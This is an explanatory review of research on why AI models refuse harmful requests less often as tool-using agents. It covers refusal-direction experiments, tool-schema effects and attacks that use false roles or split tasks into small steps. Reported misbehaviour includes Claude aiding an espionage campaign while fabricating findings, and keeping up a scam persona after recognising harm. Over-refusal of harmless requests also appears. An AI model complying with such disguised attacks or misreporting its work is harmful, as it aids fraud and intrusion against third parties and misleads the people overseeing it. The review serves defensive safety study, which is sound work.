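With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. These figures are hard to compare because Claude called no tool at all in 74% of its runs, which might reflect good judgement or just a reluctance to use tools. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided the forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. A test made up entirely of forbidden requests can't fully separate caution from inactivity. The harmless control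 tasks help a little. Claude never made a forbidden call in them, while DeepSeek V3.2 made one in 14% of runs, which suggests that some of DeepSeek's failures came from calling too many tools in general.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training doesn't fully carry over when the model is used as an agent. The survey cites the browser and coding studies as evidence, so its conclusion isn't independent of them. The conclusion is also based largely on models that are now at least one generation old.

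For current models, some evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new releases. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused more harmless ones. Outside the agent tests, the two models handled harmful requests about the same overall. These results suggest that the gap between chat and agent refusals narrowed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, at least for requests about hacking. But the agent tests used different requests from the other tests, so subtracting one result from the other would not measure the gap.

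Other Claude models give less reason to expect a steady improvement. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, in coding and computer-use safety tests. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, responded badly to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Such a decline could shrink the refusal gap without making any agent safer, because the gap also closes when a model complies with more harmful requests in chat. The agent's rate of harmful actions matters more to users than the size of the gap.

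No published experiment appears to have tested a frontier model of late 2026 on the same harmful requests in chat and as an agent. Such a test would have to distinguish the model's refusals from blocks by the filters around it. Claude Fable 5.2, like Fable 5, adds safeguards to a model that it shares with Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If a safeguard blocked a request to Fable, a researcher who saw only the outcome might mistake the block for a refusal by the model. Running Kumar and colleagues' three conditions (chat, idle tools and the full loop) on Mythos, with equal numbers of tries, would avoid most of these problems.

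## Why giving a model tools weakens refusal

Kumar and colleagues showed that a model can refuse less as an agent than in chat, but a developer who turns a chatbot into an agent changes several things at once. Suppose a chat model refuses to write a threatening letter to one of Hannah's tenants, and her developer then makes it into her mail agent. The developer adds tool schemas, an instruction to act instead of just answering, and a new system prompt that calls the model an autonomous assistant. As the agent works, mail and tool results accumulate after Hannah's request. Any of these changes might weaken the refusal. The model's training might also be a cause, since developers have mostly taught models to refuse in writing, and a tool call is a different kind of output.

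### Adding the parts of an agent one at a time

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open models on harmful requests from AgentHarm under five conditions, to separate some of these causes. In the chat condition, the system prompt described a helpful assistant and the user's message asked for an answer in prose. The agent-wording condition changed only the system prompt, which described an autonomous assistant in a live environment and told the model to issue tool calls, though the model had no tools.

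The researchers then supplied schemas for seven general tools, such as one for sending email, and for the functions each harmful task needed, but still asked for prose. They ran this condition with the full agent prompt and again without its sentence about issuing tool calls. Finally, they restored the full prompt and told the model to carry out the request with the tools. All the agent prompts left it to the model to decide which requests to carry out.

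| Model | Chat | Agent wording, no tools | Tools shown, softer prompt | Tools shown, full prompt | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
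| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Average refusal rate | 92% | 94% | 77% | 69% | 53% |

Agent wording alone had little effect, though it raised refusals by about eight percentage points in two models. Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the user had asked only for prose. Telling the models to use the tools lowered refusals further. In total, refusals fell from their chat levels by between 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B and 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal rates in chat did little to predict these differences. The two Qwen models refused almost equally often in chat, but were 24 points apart when told to use tools.

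Wording mattered more once the model had tools. Removing the one sentence about issuing tool calls raised refusals in every model, by about eight points on average.

The scoring method and the results both changed when tools were added. A language model judged the answers in the conditions without tools, while software scored the conditions with tools by checking whether the model had called the function the task needed. This probably makes the fall in refusals look smaller than it was, because a model that wrote a harmful answer in prose without calling the function would not count as complying.

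AgentHarm could also exaggerate the fall in refusals because it asks for actions that a chat model can't perform, so "I can't do that" might only mean that the model lacks tools. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded answers that mentioned only a lack of tools, but kept refusals that gave no reason, which made up 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful requests in chat and 71% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Counted the same way, the eight models also refused between 23% and 61% of harmless requests in chat. Some of the Llama models' fall may therefore come from gaining the tools to do the task. That can't explain much of the result for Qwen3-8B, which mentioned harm in 96% of its chat answers and still refused 43 percentage points less often when told to use tools.

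Each test was a single exchange, so no scaffold prompted the model to continue after a refusal. Repeated attempts may have inflated the gap in the earlier browser and coding experiments, but they can't have caused this one. When the researchers ran AgentHarm's tasks over several turns, four models refused more often and the other four refused less often.

In an earlier experiment with a weaker design, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two open models never to transfer more than $1,000 at a time. With a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 70B attempted or made forbidden transfers in up to 85% of tests, depending on how the request was framed. In chat, it had no transfer tool and correctly said that it couldn't make the transfers, so it had no way to break the rule. Rodríguez and colleagues also point out that Yu and colleagues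 never showed a model the tools while asking for prose, so they couldn't separate the effect of seeing a tool from that of being able to use it.

### What a direction in a model's activations is

Refusal rates can show which part of an agent affects refusal, but not what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a map, where a direction is a compass bearing. The same arithmetic applies to the thousands of numbers in a real list.

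To find a direction linked to harm, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Suppose the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (2, 3) gets a score along that direction of

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

A high score may accompany refusals without causing them. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can remove the direction by subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which brings the score to zero. If the model then stops refusing, the signal was probably needed for refusal. They can also restore a lost signal. If the same request scored 5 in chat but only 3.6 with tools, they add 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activations in the tool run. If the model then refuses, losing the signal helped cause its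 compliance. If it still complies, something else must be involved.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested removing and adding that direction in 13 open chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer once the direction was removed. A Llama 3 model, for example, wrote a made-up exposé of a president's heroin habit. Adding the direction made a Gemma model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga because it might be dangerous.

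A single direction may not capture every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that their directions differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals caused by a lack of ability. Restoring one direction could therefore restore refusal only partly.

These experiments also require access to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so outside researchers can run them only on open models. The models in the tool experiments described here had 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly 32 billion or fewer, and none was a frontier model of late 2026.

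### A higher threshold for refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues found that models still had information about whether a request was harmful when the request came with tools. They were testing whether tools weaken refusal by making it harder for the model to tell that a request is harmful. They took the harm direction from chat and used it to score requests that came with tools. Depending on the model, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

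The researchers then compared requests with similar harm scores. They defined a model's threshold as the score at which it refused half the time. In chat, five of the eight models had thresholds below the scores of all the harmful requests, so they usually refused even those that looked least harmful. With tools, every model's threshold rose into the range of the harmful requests' scores. For the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

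Such a change might mean that the model in Hannah's agent still refuses to email a tenant a death threat but will send a false claim that the rent is overdue, even though it would have refused to write either in chat.

Tools also lowered the harm scores for most requests, but they did not specifically suppress the signal for harm, so such suppression cannot explain the compliance. Tools shift a model's activations in many ways, and when Rodríguez and colleagues compared the shift along the harm direction with the shifts along 400 random directions, it was not unusual in any model.

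A threshold describes the model's behavior but doesn't explain what changed it. An experiment on individual neurons, the small computing units within a layer, gives a partial clue. In seven of the eight models, the harm signal depended more on one group of neurons when the model had tools and more on another group in chat. Switching off either group weakened the signal most in the setting that relied on it more. However, the researchers measured the effect on the signal, not on refusals, and groups of attention heads, another model component, didn't divide as consistently between the two settings. The neurons in the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, are harder to compare because the parts it uses vary from token to token.

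Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For each model, the researchers chose 8 to 12 requests that it refused both in chat and with tools, then had a program search for a short string of text that would make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. It broke 100% with tools and 92% in chat for Ministral-3-8B, and 20% with tools and none in chat for Gemma-4-12B. The search aimed for an agreeable opening phrase in chat and for the harmful call itself with tools, so the two tasks may not have been equally difficult.

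### The format of tool schemas

If showing tools is enough to weaken refusal, the cause could be what the schemas describe, how they describe it, or just the extra text. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They paired each of 400 harmful requests with a minimally edited harmless version. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

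They then took a direction from each model's chat activations and measured how well that direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones as parts of an agent were added. The table uses the same measure as before, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, with padding to the length of the full agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
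| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, with schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, with made-up words in the schemas | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schemas caused the largest fall in all three models. They account for about 0.10 of the paper's average of 0.136, which compares the full agent with chat and so also includes the effect of the role description and the instructions. Rewriting the schemas as plain text, with the same information about each tool but without the nesting, types and other machine-readable structure, reversed most of the fall in Llama and Mistral and about half in Qwen. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the structure had little effect.

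Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate tool schemas with taking action. They didn't test that explanation, but they tested whether the schema format causes harmful calls. They measured how Llama-3.1-8B's activations changed when the same tools appeared as schemas instead of plain text, then subtracted that change while the agent was running. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. The results are good evidence that the format is a cause of harmful calls, though a comparison with subtracting a random change of the same size would have made it stronger.

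The effect may not extend to newer commercial models. In another test, Pan and colleagues had a model judge whether each AgentHarm request was safe before it could act, with the tools described either as schemas or in plain text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.2% of harmful requests with schemas and 72.2% with plain text. Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 70.5% with schemas and 79.5% with plain text. GPT-5.4-mini refused more with schemas (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

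Pan and colleagues conclude that tools weaken the refusal signal, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues stress that the harm signal survives. Both teams computed their signal the same way, by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, but one called the result a refusal direction and the other called it a harm direction. Their results were also similar. When they applied Llama-3.1-8B's chat direction to inputs with tools, separation fell from 0.93 to 0.74 in one study and from 0.95 to 0.81 in the other, so the signal weakened but was still substantial. The teams disagree about whether that weakening explains the compliance.

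### Following a request from chat to tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this by restoring the lost signal. They began by measuring how often a refusal in chat failed to prevent an unsafe call. The refusal gap, which subtracts one overall rate from another, can't show this because it doesn't follow individual requests. They used a measure called conditioned divergence:

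conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

The 2,304 prompts written for the study covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and half of them were harmful. Each request had a chat version, a normal version with tools, and a version with tools plus added pressure or a jailbreak. Software checked the tool calls, without executing them, for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information or bypassing a required approval.

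There were 384 harmful requests, each in all three versions. Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of them in chat, or about 289. With tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. It also made unsafe calls for about 59 of the 95 requests it hadn't refused in chat, or 62%. Requests that Qwen refused in chat were therefore only slightly less likely to lead to an unsafe call. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-70B, which made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 48% of those it hadn't.

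| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | With added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the model acted carefully. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

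The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, which the chat versions didn't. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the availability of tools and the wording of the request changed together, so their experiment can't show that the tools alone caused the unsafe calls.

#### Safety reminders

A third of the prompts had a neutral system prompt, a third had one with explicit safety reminders, and a third had one that encouraged tool use. The reminders reduced conditioned divergence in every model. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen and from 25% to 23% in Mistral. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled conditioned divergence in Mistral and Command R but lowered it somewhat in the other three models.

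These comparisons are a little uneven because the reminders also applied in chat. They could change which requests the model refused there, and therefore which requests the measure counted.

#### Restoring the refusal signal

When the models were given tools, the score along the model's refusal direction fell in four of the five, and in all five a lower score made an unsafe call more likely. Gupta and colleagues then raised the score for each request to its level in chat. Qwen made unsafe calls on about 150 of 300 sampled harmful prompts, and raising the score prevented them on about 36 of those (24%). Qwen called a tool safely on roughly 14 of the 36 and called no tool on the rest.

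The share reversed was 13% in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. In every model, most reversals came from the model calling no tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

The test is reliable only if the direction captures refusal, and in two models removing it had unexpected effects. Removal should make a model refuse less, but refusals in chat rose from 78% to 94% for Qwen and from 66% to 100% for Gemma. It also cut Qwen's unsafe calls roughly in half. If adding the direction and removing it both reduce unsafe calls, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from repairing its refusal.

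Command R offers a cleaner test because removing its refusal direction lowered refusals as expected and barely affected its output on ordinary requests. Restoring the signal reversed about 12 of the roughly 36 unsafe calls it made in the sample. This supports a partial role for the signal, but there were too few unsafe calls to estimate the size of that role reliably.

### Long inputs and repeated tool calls

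An agent's input grows as it works, which might make a harmful request less prominent, but length alone doesn't have a consistent effect on refusal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the original rate according to its main text. GPT-4.1-nano also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of its extra refusals may reflect confusion rather than caution. Pan and colleagues found a small effect when they padded chat inputs only to the length of an ordinary agent prompt.

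Real agents accumulate text that is relevant to the task. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 11 multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Five were proprietary, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The researchers paired harmful questions with images, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The tools could only examine the image, for example by zooming in or reading text, so the harm was in the model's written answer.

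On average, the models failed to refuse 32% of the requests without tools and 38% with them. The rate rose in all 11 models, by 2.3 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 12.6 in GLM-5V-Turbo. Individual responses changed in both directions. On one set of about 4,000 requests, GPT-5.4 answered 194 with tools that it had refused without them, but refused 115 that it had answered without tools.

Takehi and colleagues propose that tool results dilute the context until the harmful request no longer stands out. The more tools a model called, the more often it failed to refuse requests it had refused without tools. This doesn't show that the calls caused the failures, because a model that is already going to answer has more use for further calls to examine the image.

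In their other, stronger test, the researchers let an agent call at least one tool and produce an answer. They then discarded the answer, repeated the original question and image, and asked for a new answer without allowing more tool calls. The failure rate fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. The repeated message contained no safety warning, but the second chance to answer could have helped even without the repetition. Asking for a new answer without repeating the question would have separated the two effects.

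Calling a tool seems to matter more than what the tool returns. When Takehi and colleagues gave the models a fake zoom tool that returned the whole image unchanged, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for a working one. Prompt wording also made little difference. In the five proprietary models, tools raised failures by 3.8 points with a one-line instruction to use them and by 4.2 points with a detailed procedure.

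Tools also changed how models refused. For requests that a model refused both with and without tools, it began by describing the image in 52% of its answers with tools and about 19% without. The researchers take this as a sign that tool results draw the model's attention away from safety, though describing an image before refusing isn't unsafe in itself.

### What "the system prompt" means in different experiments

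*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that agent wording hardly matters. The researchers began with GPT-4o as a chatbot and added the components of OpenHands one at a time. They ran each of ten harmful requests three times.

| Setup | Clear refusals out of 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 |
| User's goal also placed in the system prompt | 28 |
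| Browser actions added, chosen step by step | 22 |
| History of actions and web pages added | 16 |

With all the components in place, the agent completed the harmful task in 10 of 30 runs. Chiang and colleagues list as one cause that the scaffold copied the user's harmful goal into the system prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues left the goal in the user's message and changed only the description of the assistant. The results don't conflict, since a model trained to prioritize the system prompt might well treat a harmful goal there as the developer's instruction.

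The system prompt can also matter in other ways. The safety reminders in *Behavior Beyond Text* added a rule about harm, and *AgentHarm* found that an instruction to refuse made a large difference. A developer who reads that "the system prompt" has little effect needs to know whether the researchers changed the assistant's role, the position of the user's request, or the rules.

The evidence that copying the goal weakens refusal is thin, because the difference was two runs out of 30 and both could have come from the same request. OpenHands also paraphrased the goal before copying it. When Chiang and colleagues switched off the paraphrasing in the complete agent, the agent clearly refused in four more runs, perhaps because paraphrasing had made some requests sound milder.

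Their results for step-by-step action and for history are somewhat stronger, at six runs each. Planning all the actions in advance produced three fewer refusals than having no actions, while choosing them step by step produced six fewer. A model that chooses only its next click may be less likely to consider the whole task. The history could have the diluting effect that Takehi and colleagues propose, but it also came with a working browser, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of being able to act.

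The findings on whether the tools themselves weaken refusal are harder to reconcile. Chiang and colleagues found that a list of browser actions had no effect as long as the user's goal was not in the system prompt, and Kumar and colleagues found that unused tools made little difference. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools lowered refusals in all eight open models they tested, even when the user asked for prose. The difference may come from the models, or from the fact that Rodríguez and colleagues supplied the exact functions needed for the harm. Running their five conditions on a proprietary model would help to settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so.

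### Training on text alone

Refusal learned in text can carry over to tools, which we wouldn't expect if models complied as agents because they had learned to refuse only in text. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained open models to refuse in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested them with a tool on different requests. The rate of harmful calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and by 54.8 in Hermes-3, but by only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each result came from a single training run, however, and other runs were inconclusive.

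The same paper, like Cartagena and Teixeira's, found written refusals alongside harmful tool calls. Before any extra training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B refused to retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, but in the same output it called the tool that retrieves the record.

The decision to call a tool may depend on a process partly separate from refusal. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction for making calls and finds that a scaffold's prompt strongly inclines the model to call a tool by default whenever there is a task, so other features have to suppress the call. A refusal could shape the text without suppressing the call enough to stop it, which would also explain why restoring the refusal signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls.

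Training for tool use may be part of the cause. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that further training on apparently harmless agent tasks can make a model more willing to carry out harmful ones. On this account, a model learns to refuse, then partly unlearns this as it becomes a better agent. That fits Pan and colleagues' suggestion about schemas better than the idea that safety training never covered tools.

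Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gap came from a model's first training on text, its safety training, its training on tools or some combination of these. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of a model that differ in only one stage. For frontier models, only the companies that build them can do that. Takehi and colleagues found that tools also weakened refusal in all five proprietary models in their main test, by 2.3 to 5.2 points. They couldn't examine those models' activations to see whether the cause was the same as in the open models.

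## Harmful tasks presented as legitimate work or split into small steps

In most of the experiments described so far, the model received the whole harmful request in plain words. Whoever controls the scaffold can also keep a task's purpose out of the model's input.

Suppose a fraudster wants Hannah's tenants to pay their rent into the wrong bank account. The fraudster could give an agent a false role by telling it that it works for the building's management company and that the company has just changed banks. Attackers can also reframe the goal, changing the stated purpose of the task rather than who wants it done. Amazon's researchers did this when they asked Fable 5 to fix code instead of asking it to review the code for security issues. In both cases the model can read the whole task but has only the user's word for the reason behind it.

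The fraudster could also split the work among subagents, a method researchers call task decomposition. One subagent tidies a list of names and addresses, another drafts a polite reminder that rent is due, and a third puts the payment details into a template. Ordinary software then combines the results and sends the letters. A property manager's office does the same work every month. The letters are fraudulent because the bank account belongs to the fraudster, and no call to the model includes that information.

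### Harm that belongs to the plan

A model can base a refusal only on what is in its input, and a filter that reads one request at a time can use only that request. Some harmful plans consist entirely of steps that people also request for legitimate purposes. A check that allows legitimate requests may therefore allow every step of such a plan, even if it would have blocked the plan as a whole.

A stricter check doesn't solve this. If it blocks 5% of ordinary-looking steps at random, a fraudulent plan of 20 such steps has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being blocked at least once. But a legitimate job of 20 similar steps has the same chance, and the fraudster's scaffold can reword the blocked step or send it to another company's model.

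Splitting an attack into small steps is less effective when one of the steps is harmful in itself. Copying passwords from a company's server is a crime unless the company has agreed to it, and it doesn't look innocent even as a separate task. The attacker also needs a false role to explain why the step is allowed.

The company that runs the model can also compare weeks of calls from one account, including how fast they arrive and which servers they concern. This works only if the calls reach the same company through accounts it can connect, and some of the steps will probably have run before the pattern is clear.

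### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case combined a false role with tasks split into small steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

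The group's scaffold used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks and pass them to subagents. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also posed as employees of security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to an attack and which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based this estimate on the pace and volume of the requests, which peaked at several operations a second, far faster than a person could direct.

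It isn't clear how much the division of tasks hid from Claude. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out parts of the attacks without access to the wider malicious context, but it also reports that Claude tracked campaigns over several days, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and documented each attack from beginning to end. A model doing that work had much of the plan in its input. Some steps, such as creating an account the intruders could use to return, would look alarming even in isolation unless the system's owner had agreed to them. The false role therefore probably did more to mislead Claude than the division of tasks did, at least for the instances that coordinated the others.

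Anthropic eventually detected the sustained pattern of activity across calls, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

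#### The outside sceptics

Many security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous or as important as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, stonewalling and nonsense. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work Claude did, not the share of requests it granted. The company didn't publish a count of refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often the false role worked.

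Ars Technica also pointed out that few of the attacks succeeded and that the group used familiar tools, which defenders can already detect. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* adds that Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it linked the attackers to China.

The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, found the 90% figure hard to believe and described "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had largely coordinated them.

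These objections mostly concern how independent and effective Claude was, and cast less doubt on Anthropic's account of how the group got past Claude's refusals. Mitrokotsa accepted that the attackers had presented their tasks as legitimate tests and split them into smaller pieces. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, thought the story was probably overstated but said the division of tasks was believable.

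### How the method had spread by September 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used this operating model. Anyone can download public frameworks that supply much of the scaffold. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Some operations ran for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

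In one campaign, a single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about 30, so the low success rate that sceptics noted in 2025 was not a fixed limit. The activist's targets were different and may have been easier, however, and both counts come from Anthropic.

#### Which Claude models the attackers used

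The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models except in one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. That case probably involved Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities. Zhipu gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

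Zhipu's retreat is good evidence that Fable's safeguards can deter a capable group. The lack of other cases is weaker evidence, because Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and the public could use Fable for only a little over nine weeks of that time. Mythos 5 had been released only to selected partners. Anthropic also chose only notable cases from those it had detected.

#### Cases that test the argument about small steps

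Four of the operations show how well Claude and its safeguards coped when the purpose was partly hidden.

| Operation | How the operators hid the purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian developer of phishing and spying tools | Divided projects into harmless-looking web development tasks | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the work was divided |
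| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Concealed what their software was for and spread the work across sessions | The safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| A buyer in Moscow getting around European trade controls | Asked for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents | Claude did the work, and Anthropic called each request "individually mundane" |
| A Chinese studio running fake profiles on dating apps | Wrote a system prompt like that of an ordinary companion app | Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled |

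The Iranian case comes closest to a comparison between open and divided requests, and it supports the argument. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The Moscow case is an imperfect example of this pattern because the buyer also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around trade controls. At least some calls therefore included the purpose, and checking each call on its own could have caught them.

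The deception on the dating apps could not be seen from any single conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 real people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. In a few of the sampled exchanges, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, so a hidden purpose can't explain those failures.

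The dating studio also divided its work among AI companies, so none of them could see the whole operation in its own records. Claude held the conversations, another developer's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model produced the pictures. The French-speaking activist used stolen access keys, which mixed the attack with the traffic of the keys' rightful owners.

Another operator ran a platform for virologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing, because the developers had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic detected all these operations, but it can't say what share of similar ones it missed.

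### Harmful requests inside a programming project

Experiments let researchers compare the same request with and without a legitimate-looking setting, which reports of real attacks don't allow. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, gave 204 harmful requests to GitHub Copilot running on each of four models (Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro). They tested the resulting 816 combinations of request and model in four settings between April and June 2026.

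| Setting | Harmful answers out of 816 |
|---|---|
| Request made directly in chat | 8 |
| Request placed in a data file for the agent to read and answer | 8 |
| Single instruction to add the request and an answer to a program | 8 |
| Longer programming project | 816 |

The longer project followed a fixed script that began with routine programming and then presented the harmful requests as data for testing a different model. Kumar and Maple supplied the requests, and the agent itself wrote the answers into the project's files. The first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges. All eight failures in chat involved requests about software.

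Studies of single requests had already found that models refuse less as agents. Here the models ran in the same coding agent in all four settings, so the scaffold can't explain the difference. Using a file or a program can't explain it either, since a single instruction of either kind worked no better than chat. The earlier exchanges in the project seem to have made the harmful request look like part of a job already under way.

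Near the end of the experiment, however, the script openly asked the agent to write harmful answers, and the agent wrote them in full. A check on that exchange alone, or on the files it produced, could have caught them. The results are strong evidence that reframing a goal over several exchanges can defeat refusal, but they don't show that splitting a task into steps can make the harm undetectable.

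The perfect score is also less precise than it looks, because the answers aren't independent. Kumar and Maple usually added the requests in small batches and started a new session for each combination of model and setting. If that means one long session per model, the 816 harmful answers came from only four sessions. Once a model has answered one batch, those answers are part of its input for the next.

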